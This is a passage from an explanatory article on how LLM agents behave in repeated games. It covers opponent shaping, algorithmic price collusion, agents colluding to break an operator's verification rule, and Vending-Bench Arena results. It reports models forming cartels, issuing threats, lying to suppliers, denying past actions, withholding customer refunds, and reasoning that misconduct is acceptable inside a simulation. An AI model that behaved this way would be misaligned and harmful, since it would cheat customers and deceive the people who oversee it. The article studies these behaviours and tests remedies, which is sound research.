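Language models already adapt to the history in their prompts, which is the ability the argument starts from. Researchers have also begun to measure how models infer what kind of co-player they face. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against fixed strategies. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers estimate how likely the model thinks the co-player is to always cooperate,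 and how likely the model itself is to defect. Taking the same measurements before and after training in a mixed pool could show whether the pool improves inference.

The next step is less certain. In tests by Jung and colleagues, for instance, Qwen3-8B resisted extortionate programs. An extortioner gains little against such a model, so the pressure that is supposed to lead to cooperation may never develop.

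Weis and colleagues' agents defected when they knew who their co-players were, so training in a pool of agents that can easily recognise each other might not have the same effect. Language-model agents often have names, and they may reveal their developer or instructions in conversation. But Piche's results don't count against the method, because the small networks also failed without varied co-players. Nobody has yet reported the decisive experiment, which would train language models in a mixed pool with and without identity labels.

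### Shaping a language model as it learns

However, language models can influence a co-player's learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced a method called ShapeLLM and tested it with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. Each copy gave its move as a single letter, without written reasoning or conversation.

One copy, an ordinary learner, saw the rules and the previous round's moves, and updated its weights after every 20-round episode to increase its own score. The other copy, the shaper, kept its weights fixed for five episodes and then updated them according to its total score over all 100 rounds. The shaper could therefore raise its total score by giving up points in the first episode, if doing so made the learner easier to exploit in the other four.

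The shaper's prompt included a running count of outcomes, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3", which carried over between episodes. The shaper had no access to the learner's weights, but if an update made the learner more cooperative, the count would gradually reflect this.

The researchers tried five games. In Matching Pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses one if they differ. In Chicken, each player can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 2 points. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both lose 5. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare gets 3 and the one hunting stag gets nothing. The last game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the shaper received a bonus for mutual cooperation.

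Average points per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, players got 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the other player got 0. The shaper's 3.96 is more than extortion could achieve, because an extortioner has to leave its co-player with at least the 1 point it could get by always defecting, which limits the extortioner's average to about 3.67. The learner facing the shaper got only 0.10, less than it would have got by always defecting, so it was no longer giving in because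 doing so raised its score, but because it had failed to learn its best response.

During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The learner may have been stuck cooperating because it had almost stopped trying to defect, and reinforcement learning can't reward a move that an agent never makes. The researchers had a similar problem when they reversed the order of the options in the prompt. Both models began by cooperating almost every time, and in some runs they kept doing so until the researchers added an incentive to try both moves.

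In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair's combined score rose from 2 points a round to 4.06, out of a possible 6. By that measure the shaper made play more efficient, but the learner earned only a tenth of what it would have earned from mutual defection. In Chicken, the combined score stayed at about 4 and only the split between the two players changed.

A longer record alone did not produce these results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a count of outcomes within each episode, both still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The shaper also succeeded against learners with different initial levels of cooperation. Its advantage was smaller when the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, with 3.50 points to the learner's 0.53. But the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, and tested each shaper only against the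 learner it had trained with.

### When influence leads to cooperation

Influence over a co-player tends to lead to cooperation when it is mutual and to exploitation when it is one-way. Weis and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they used the same game and kind of network throughout. A new agent extorted an adaptive agent whose weights could not change, while two extortioners that continued to learn moved towards cooperation. In the ShapeLLM experiments, only the shaper took account of how its play affected later updates. The researchers did not pair two shapers, so it is unknown whether they would cooperate.

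For cooperation to grow, each agent has to reward the other's cooperation and be able to change its own behavior in response. Symmetry alone isn't enough, since two ordinary learners usually defect, as do two extortioners with fixed rules.

The outcome also depends on the game's payoffs. Matching Pennies has no joint gain, so influence can only move points from one player to the other. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best in the same outcome, and a self-interested shaper leads the learner there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a shaper can either exploit the learner or lead it to mutual cooperation. The bonus raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, above the 4 it could get by exploiting the learner. The shaper then taught the learner to cooperate and cooperated itself.

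Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' points did not work as well. Cooperating then always earned the shaper a higher reward, even against a defector, so in equilibrium the shaper cooperated and the learner defected. With the bonus, the shaper still earned a higher reward by retaliating against a defector than by cooperating.

A player can also resist extortion by refusing to cooperate unconditionally. Chen and Fu describe "unbending" strategies, fixed rules against which an extortioner earns the most by offering an equal split. One example is a generous tit-for-tat that always returns cooperation and forgives a quarter of defections. Against the extortioner in the earlier example, this strategy averages about 1.29 points a round, less than the 1.5 it would get by always cooperating. But the extortioner gets only 1.71 and would get 2 by returning every cooperative move, so an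 extortioner that can learn has a reason to become fair. According to Chen and Fu, people in experiments often resist extortion this way, even though they earn less by doing so.

A fixed strategy can therefore protect an agent or leave it exposed, depending on the strategy. ShapeLLM needs a co-player that updates its weights between episodes, which deployed language models usually don't do. Garcia Segura and colleagues expect the risk to grow if models keep training on their interactions with other agents. However, Weis and colleagues demonstrated extortion against an agent with frozen weights that adapted only in context, much as deployed models do.

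## Pricing agents and high prices

When two sellers cooperate, their customers can lose more than the sellers gain. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus the total number of units they bring to market. This is a Cournot game, in which firms choose quantities and those quantities determine the price.

| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
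|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Collusion | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| One firm cheats | 45 and 30 | 45 | 2,025 and 1,350 | about 2,813 |

The buyers' gain is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay. At a price of 40, the first of the 80 units is worth about 120 to its buyer and the last is worth 40, so buyers gain 40 a unit on average, or 3,200 in total.

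Competition is the equilibrium of a single round. If both firms cut output to 30, each gains 200 and buyers lose 1,400. The firms face a social dilemma, because either could then raise its output to 45 and earn 2,025 for one round. The threat of a permanent return to competition prevents this if the continuation probability is at least 225/425, or about 0.53, by the same arithmetic as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

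Collusion raises the firms' efficiency from 89% to 100%, so it would look like a success in an experiment that scored only the firms. With the buyers included, it lowers efficiency from 89% to 75%.

### GPT-4 sets prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, first posted in 2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarises that experiment and repeats it with a newer model.

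Two agents set prices for similar products that cost 1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first sells

q₁ = 100 · e₁/(e₁ + e₂ + 1), where e₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25)

and e₂ has the same form. A seller that charges slightly more than its rival therefore loses some customers but not all of them. In the equilibrium of a single round, both charge 1.47, sell 94 units between them and earn about 22 each. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 for each product and sell only 73 units, but each firm would earn about 34. If one firm then cut its price to 1.66, it would earn about 41 until the other reacted.

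A match lasts 300 rounds. Before each round, an agent sees up to 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits, along with its rival's prices, and reads the notes it wrote in the previous round. It doesn't know the demand formula. The agents can't exchange messages, unlike those that formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses.

The researchers compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The cautious prompt added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The aggressive prompt suggested trying risky options and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

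GPT-4, now several generations old, played 21 matches with each prompt. Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They were much higher with the cautious prompt, and exceeded the monopoly price in some matches. Many of these pairs earned close to monopoly profits, although neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

One possible reason is that the agents wanted to avoid a price war, as they often wrote in their notes, especially with the cautious prompt. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished matches, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about price wars, and ran the next step again. The agent then charged significantly more. Notes about undercutting led it to charge less.

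### The replication on DeepSeek

In September 2026, Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025, keeping the prompts and the number of matches the same. The cautious prompt again produced significantly higher prices. With the cautious prompt, 76% of matches ended above the competitive price, but only one of the 21 ended above the monopoly price. With the aggressive prompt, 29% of matches ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

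The replication therefore confirms that wording matters, but not that prices are high with both prompts. One sentence in the prompt determined whether these sellers overcharged at all. Multiplying all the prices by 3.2 or 10 made no significant difference, although Han and colleagues had found that scaling the payoffs changed cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

DeepSeek's notes also mentioned price wars. Agents with the cautious prompt wrote 73.5% of the sentences about avoiding one, and agents with the aggressive prompt wrote most of the sentences about escalation. Garra couldn't afford to repeat the test with replaced notes, so the DeepSeek evidence is only correlational.

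### Differences between sellers

Two copies of one model with the same prompt may coordinate unusually easily. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the same demand formula but made the sellers differ. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompts gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic sellers a discount factor of zero. Each condition had ten matches of up to 1,000 rounds, which ended early if prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

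The last column below shows how far the price moved from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%).

| Sellers | Final price | Competitive price | Above competitive price | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% | 32% |
| One can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% | 23% |
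| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% | 67% |
| One model, one fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 1.47 | 2% | 7% |
| One model, one adaptive Q-learner | 1.58 | 1.47 | 8% | 24% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 26% |

A Q-learner is an older kind of reinforcement-learning program that stores an estimate of the profit from each price. Earlier research had shown that two Q-learners can learn to keep prices high, but pairs of one Q-learner and one language model never settled, and neither did the groups of five. For these markets, the table gives the lowest price in the last round, so it understates the average.

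In Keppo and colleagues' markets, the demand formula gives a lower competitive price when there are more sellers, so the table compares each market with its own competitive price. On that measure, four sellers charge about as much above the competitive price as two do, and five charge at least 15% above it. Keppo and colleagues instead compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which puts five sellers only 3% above the competitive price. Larger markets get less of the possible gain from collusion, except for the market with three sellers, who reached the monopoly price of 2.00 exactly. They may have settled there partly because it is a round number.

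Hiding the rival's prices from one seller had a large effect. In a typical match, that seller kept its price at 1.60 and didn't respond when its rival tried to raise prices. The rival noticed this and settled on 1.55 to take some of the seller's customers. Theory predicts this undercutting, since a seller can't punish price cuts it doesn't see.

Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly affected the price, although the pair took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two equal models. The larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually followed it. Differences in ability alone may therefore not protect buyers from high prices.

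GPT-5-mini reacted less to the same changes. Two patient copies settled on a price 57% above the competitive price. The gap fell to 36% when one copy was myopic and to 42% when prices were hidden from one copy. Both mixed pairs still charged more than the monopoly price, so "fragile" describes the DeepSeek sellers better than the GPT-5-mini sellers.

### After collusion has formed

Regulators usually step in after prices have gone up. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied collusion that had already started. It saved the histories of pairs of agents that had begun colluding, then resumed each history with one thing changed. The experiment used code checking instead of a market. Each agent tested a program and reported whether it had a bug, and its partner accepted or rejected the report. The operator's rule allowed an agent to accept a report only after reading the complete test log,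 but the log was always too long for the 200-character messages. Agents earned ten points for each verdict that matched the truth, so accepting a report based on a summary usually earned points. When both agents accepted, they were colluding against the operator by breaking its rule.

| Share of episodes in which both accepted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
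| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude. The reward was therefore needed to start the collusion, but the history in the prompts was enough to continue it. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

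When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one partner, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced colluder colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for pairs of new agents. Gemini pairs did so in 13 of 15 runs with an experienced colluder and 4 of 15 without one. DeepSeek pairs always did, with or without an experienced colluder.

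These results don't contradict those of Keppo and colleagues. Keppo's sellers already differed from each other in the first round, so they never had a long record of high prices to rely on. Cahyono intervened only after collusion had formed, and used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, which may be the pairs most likely to keep colluding.

The incentives also differ. A seller in a high-price market can gain immediately by undercutting its rival. In the code-checking task, an agent that accepts correct work earns its ten points whatever its partner does. Neither agent gains by deviating, so their cooperation doesn't depend on threats. After the reward stops, neither accepting nor rejecting earns anything, so the agents lose nothing by continuing their habit. Price collusion could therefore be easier to break up than Cahyono's percentages suggest.

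Only a small pilot tested what happens when a firm in a market is replaced. Cahyono ran five markets for 30 rounds with GPT-6-Luna and Fish's cautious prompt. In three of them, both firms' prices settled between 1.70 and about 2.31. With the original firms, prices stayed in that range for all of the next 30 rounds, counted across the three markets. With one firm replaced, they did so in only 9 of 30. Customers did not benefit, because the new firms opened even higher, near the maximum price the prompt allowed. To test whether price collusion survives a new partner, researchers would need newcomers that price competitively by default. DeepSeek-V3.1 with the aggressive prompt might work.

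### What the agents see and how often they decide

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running on Gemini Pro played a Cournot game. An agent that chose x units when the total was X earned bx − xX. If b is 120, these payoffs are the same as the firms' in the example at the start of this section. But here the price rises with the total quantity, so the agents are like buyers who hold back purchases to keep the price low, at the seller's expense.

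This cost is easier to see in a second game, in which two agents bid for a resource worth 2 in total. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays its bid. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each gains 0.9, but the seller receives 0.2 instead of 1. Yao and colleagues describe low bidding as the socially optimal outcome because they count only the bidders' gains.

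Agents told to consider only the current round moved to the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds explored cautiously and changed their bids slowly. They reached the low-bid outcome when the prompt explained that everyone could gain by bidding less, and advised them to signal with a low bid, match cooperation and punish exploitation. This shows that Gemini can carry out a collusive plan it is given, but not that it would come up with one itself. In larger groups, the plan worked only if agents could see each player's choices, not just the total. Keppo's sellers similarly needed to see their rivals' prices.

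*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines ways a company might connect a model to a market. It mainly studies sellers of identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer and competition normally drives the price down almost to cost. Agents that read the raw record of both sellers' prices and chose one price each round kept prices high. Other agents decided only every 25 rounds. They read a summary of their own past profits and gave a probability for each possible price, and a program drew prices from those probabilities. When these agents played copies of themselves, prices fell towards cost.

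Several features changed together here, so the comparison doesn't show which one was responsible. A plausible reason is that a raw record makes a pattern such as "we both charge 10" easy to see and continue. In a summary of profits, a failed attempt at a high price looks like a bad price, so the agent tries it less often.

Prices in mixed markets did not always settle. In some of these markets, an agent that read the raw record kept its price high while its rival learned to charge slightly less. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. Both sellers charged more than cost throughout, without agreeing on a price or keeping one steady.

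### Reciprocity or poor optimisation?

High prices do not prove that sellers are rewarding and punishing each other. A seller that searches badly for its best price may get stuck at a high one, and two such sellers would look as if they were colluding.

The best evidence for reciprocity is that prices responded to changes that should affect it. Replacing GPT-4's notes raised its prices, and DeepSeek-R1 sellers charged 1.80 when told to value the future and 1.47 when told not to. Sellers also charged less when they could not see a rival's prices. A seller stuck at a random high price would not be expected to respond to any of these changes.

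Measurements of retaliation itself are less convincing. Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depends on both prices in the previous round:

pᵢ(t) = constant + γ · pᵢ(t − 1) + λ · pⱼ(t − 1),

where γ measures how much the seller repeats its own price and λ how much it follows its rival's. With the cautious prompt, γ was 0.484 and λ was 0.103 for GPT-4. If its rival permanently cut its price by 10 cents, GPT-4 would eventually follow by λ/(1 − γ) times that amount, or about 2 cents.

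That estimated response is too weak to deter cheating. If a firm cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.66, its rival would lower its own price only to about 1.87, and the firm would then earn about 39 a round, up from 34. GPT-4 might, however, react more strongly to a large cut than to the ordinary fluctuations behind this estimate.

For DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra found γ of 0.919 and λ of 0.077, so a seller eventually matches nearly all of a rival's price cut, but very slowly. With the aggressive prompt, λ was higher, at 0.165, yet prices were lower. If retaliation kept prices up, we would expect the stronger reaction to go with higher prices. Two sellers drifting towards the same price would also appear to follow each other.

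Some sellers set their prices badly. At their average price of 2.31, two patient GPT-5-mini sellers would earn about 24 each, barely more than the 22 they would earn by competing and far less than the 34 they would earn if both charged 1.92. Myopic copies, which care only about the current round, should have charged 1.47 but charged 1.05, at which they would earn about 2 each. GPT-5-mini seems to have charged a lot because it was patient, or very little because it was myopic, without working out the best price in either case.

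Keppo and colleagues also tested a DeepSeek-R1 seller with no rival. It settled at 1.82, almost the same price that two patient sellers each charged. This could be a coincidence, or each seller in the pair may have been pricing partly as if it had no rival.

High prices can arise even without reasoning. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning programs against each other for 10 million rounds. In most pairings prices fell close to cost, but two copies of a program called UCB kept prices near the maximum. UCB favors options that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. It learns only from its own profit and is not designed to punish competitors.

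Both explanations probably apply, to degrees that vary by model. Forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round would test them more directly. A reciprocating rival should retaliate and then return to the high price, while a rival that keeps its price high out of inertia should hardly change it. Yao and colleagues report that Gemini agents stopped giving weight to others' payoffs as soon as an opponent broke the pattern, but their published example of a cooperative prompt told the agent to punish exploitation.

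### Warnings, damages, entry and enforced rules

Garra compared three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven matches for each remedy and prompt. The percentages again place prices on a scale from the competitive price (0%) to the monopoly price (100%), so negative values are below the competitive price.

| Remedy | Price, cautious prompt | Share of the way to monopoly | Price, aggressive prompt | Share of the way to monopoly |
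|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | 1.40 | −17% |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 24% | 1.45 | −4% |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 8% | 1.43 | −9% |
| New entrant | 1.33 | −37% | 1.29 | −57% |

The warning said an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. It cut the overcharge by more than half, but prices still ended above the competitive level in six of the seven matches with the cautious prompt.

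When Keppo and colleagues instructed two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the sellers' price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. This effect is much larger than the one Garra found, perhaps because the sellers received a direct order, while Garra's agents only read about a possible penalty. But sellers that price this close to cost earn almost nothing, so few firms would add the instruction voluntarily.

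Expected damages changed the agents' profits instead of their instructions. Each round, a program estimated the chance that a regulator would detect the overcharging. This chance rose with the average price over the last 25 rounds. The program multiplied it by a running total of each seller's recent overcharges and subtracted the result from that seller's profit. The agents received only the reduced profit, with no mention of a regulator.

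By Garra's formula, two sellers that colluded fully and kept charging 1.92 would each lose about 16 of their 34 points a round to damages, leaving them with less than the 22 they would earn by competing. If they colluded moderately and charged 1.65, they would still keep about 27. But prices fell to 1.51, so either the sellers failed to find the more profitable price or the damages made it too difficult to maintain.

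Cahyono's unexplained penalty had little effect, perhaps because the agents experienced it for only four episodes, whereas Garra's sellers had 300 rounds to notice that high prices earned less. Explaining the penalty made a large difference for GPT-6-Luna, so a company that wants quick results should probably tell its agents why they are being fined.

The entrant was a simple program that chose a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 every round. Adding a third seller lowered the competitive price for the two language models from 1.47 to 1.39, which accounts for some of the drop. Both models then priced even lower. But when Keppo and colleagues added a third patient language model, prices rose to the monopoly level. An entrant seems to help buyers if the other sellers can't draw it into raising prices. A program that ignores its rivals meets that condition, but an ordinary new firm running the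 same language model might not.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement against collusion in Cournot markets with several products. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that language models in such markets divide the products between them, so that each firm faces less competition. The new study compared markets without rules, markets where the prompt banned collusion, and markets where a program checked the public results for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a published list. The program never changed the firms' decisions directly.

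Each regime was tested in 90 matches, using six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 45 matches (50%) without rules and 5 (5.6%) with enforcement. Average severity fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. The enforced regime also gave agents public information about the rules, so some of its effect may come from clearer explanation rather than the penalties.

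These percentages aren't comparable across studies, because the games and measures differ. But in both studies that compared words with penalties on sellers' profits, the penalties reduced collusion more. Garra's penalty would be harder to apply in a real market, because his formula uses the exact competitive price. A regulator would have to estimate that price from costs and demand it can't fully observe, and if the estimate were too low, it would fine sellers who were competing.

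## Agents run rival businesses and trade real goods

The sellers in Fish's experiment made one decision per round and could not talk. Real sellers can also write to each other, supply each other and break promises. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gives models more of this freedom in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine. It finds suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row has to stop.

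One simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model adapts only through the recent messages in its prompt and the notes it keeps.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each model only on its own balance. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew that their rivals were also AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Agents could report each other to the management, which never acted on the reports. Every report got the same automatic reply, "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon," according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

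Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a seller can take nearly all of them by charging slightly less than its rivals.

### Price agreements from February to June

In February 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulation, where the model formed a cartel with its rivals. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The model also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and, simulated months later, denied having done so.

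Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, but less often than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Claude model. After one agreement, Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34%. To enforce such agreements, it warned a rival that had cut prices that the rival would run out of money first in a price war, because Opus 4.8 and a partner had larger reserves. Opus 4.8 stated this threat openly, whereas Fish and Garra had to estimate from price movements whether their sellers would retaliate.

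Opus 4.8 turned down a price agreement, apparently to avoid a penalty in the simulation rather than because it judged collusion to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given ethical reasons. A simulated year is long enough for a model to learn that collusion goes unpunished, and one that refused only to avoid a penalty may then start colluding.

In June, Andon Labs ran five games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined price cartels in an earlier round. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

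Five games are too few to compare the models, so Andon Labs also looked at other business simulations it runs internally. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference, because Fable 5 also wrote about coordination more than twice as often per email.

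Fable 5 proposed cartels but finished with less money than both of its rivals, including GPT-5.5, which had refused to join. This makes sense when customers look for the lowest price. If two of three sellers agree to charge more, the third can undercut them slightly and sell to almost everyone.

However, the final balances are a poor measure of whether collusion is profitable, because they also depend on how well each model buys its stock. Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the May round. It had sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and had accepted about twice the price that Opus 4.7 negotiated with suppliers.

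### A price agreement undercut by one cent

The July round had six games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes how the first cartel began and ended. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the agents $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

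Suppose that the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them, and that customers always choose the cheapest machine or split evenly if prices are equal. The table shows what Sol earns per day in each case:

| Prices | Bottles Sol sells | Sol's profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | 10 | $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | 30 | $19.20 |
| All charge $2.14 | 10 | $6.40 |

Sol gains $12.70 on the day it cheats. Once its rivals have matched its price, it earns only 10 cents a day less than under the agreement, so it would take 127 days for those losses to cancel out the gain. Opus 5's response was therefore far too mild to deter Sol. If both rivals had dropped their price to $1.50 for two days, Sol would have lost $13, slightly more than it gained, but each rival would have lost $13 too.

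The threat of a permanent price war would have deterred cheating for most of the year. Sol may have predicted that its rivals would respond mildly, or planned only one day ahead, like Qwen in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It offered to divide the products among the sellers and set minimum prices, while planning to undercut its rivals on the most profitable items. It also sold stock to rivals at a discount on condition that they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. This resembles extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

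Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 may not have been the least reliable partner, because these totals don't account for how many truces each model made.

Sol won the July round with an average of about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5's better-known result of about $11,182 comes from the version with one machine and no rivals. TechRepublic and some others mistakenly report that Opus 5 achieved it in competition with other agents.

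Opus 5 also kept money it owed to customers. It paid $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. But Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance, so they barely affected its result.

### No cartels in September

In September, Andon Labs ran four games between newer models, and none of the three colluded.

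| Round | Models and average final balance | Games | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ahead of Fable 5 | 5 | Fable 5 proposed every price agreement |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | 6 | Opus 5 took part in every game |
| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | 4 | None |

The September models together earned about $26,550 a game, roughly 50% more than the July models. Agents can therefore do well in the Arena without price agreements. The comparison doesn't show that collusion lowers earnings, because the newer models may be better at running the business, and Kimi K3 lowered the July total.

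Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. This was a large change from Opus 5 two months earlier, but Opus 5.5 didn't learn it from its rivals during the game. It is a different model, and its developer's training is the more likely cause. The rivals also differed, since Opus 5 had faced one that proposed a cartel, while Opus 5.5 played against two models that did not collude.

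All three September models still lied to suppliers. (Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's prompt or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.) In a game without rivals, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for each soda, then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had asked for but not received. The second supplier matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. All three models would have passed a test for cartels alone, so a model that refuses to collude is not necessarily honest in its other dealings.

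### What limits the Arena evidence

The June, July and September rounds included only 15 games in total, and each round used different models. The thousands of messages in a single game are not independent observations, because a rival's early cheating may harm every later agreement in that game. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the results as closer to individual observations than to a firm basis for comparing how trustworthy the models are.

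The instructions matter too, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Garra's markets. The Arena prompt makes profit the primary goal, with the model "judged solely on your bank account balance". The Arena therefore shows what these models do when they are told to pursue money and management never acts. A company might give its agent other goals as well, or check its emails. But not every model colluded under this prompt, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the cartels.

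Many of the agents also knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were only part of the simulation, and Opus 4.8 decided that coordinating prices was acceptable because the simulation's rules seemed to allow it. A model that reasons this way might behave better when real people could lose money. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested could also behave better in a simulation than it would in a real business.

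A year's final balance doesn't show when cooperation rose or fell, which is the most serious gap for the question of repeated interaction. A monthly count of new, kept and broken agreements would show whether agents became more reliable partners or learned to distrust each other. Memory would complicate the answer, because the software compresses earlier messages when the prompt fills up. An agent might go on trusting a rival because the compressed version leaves out that the rival cheated. Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning effort had its messages compressed more than twice as often as Opus 4.7.

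### Claude agents sell their owners' belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a market where agents traded real goods for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, so the agents' bargains had real consequences. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100.

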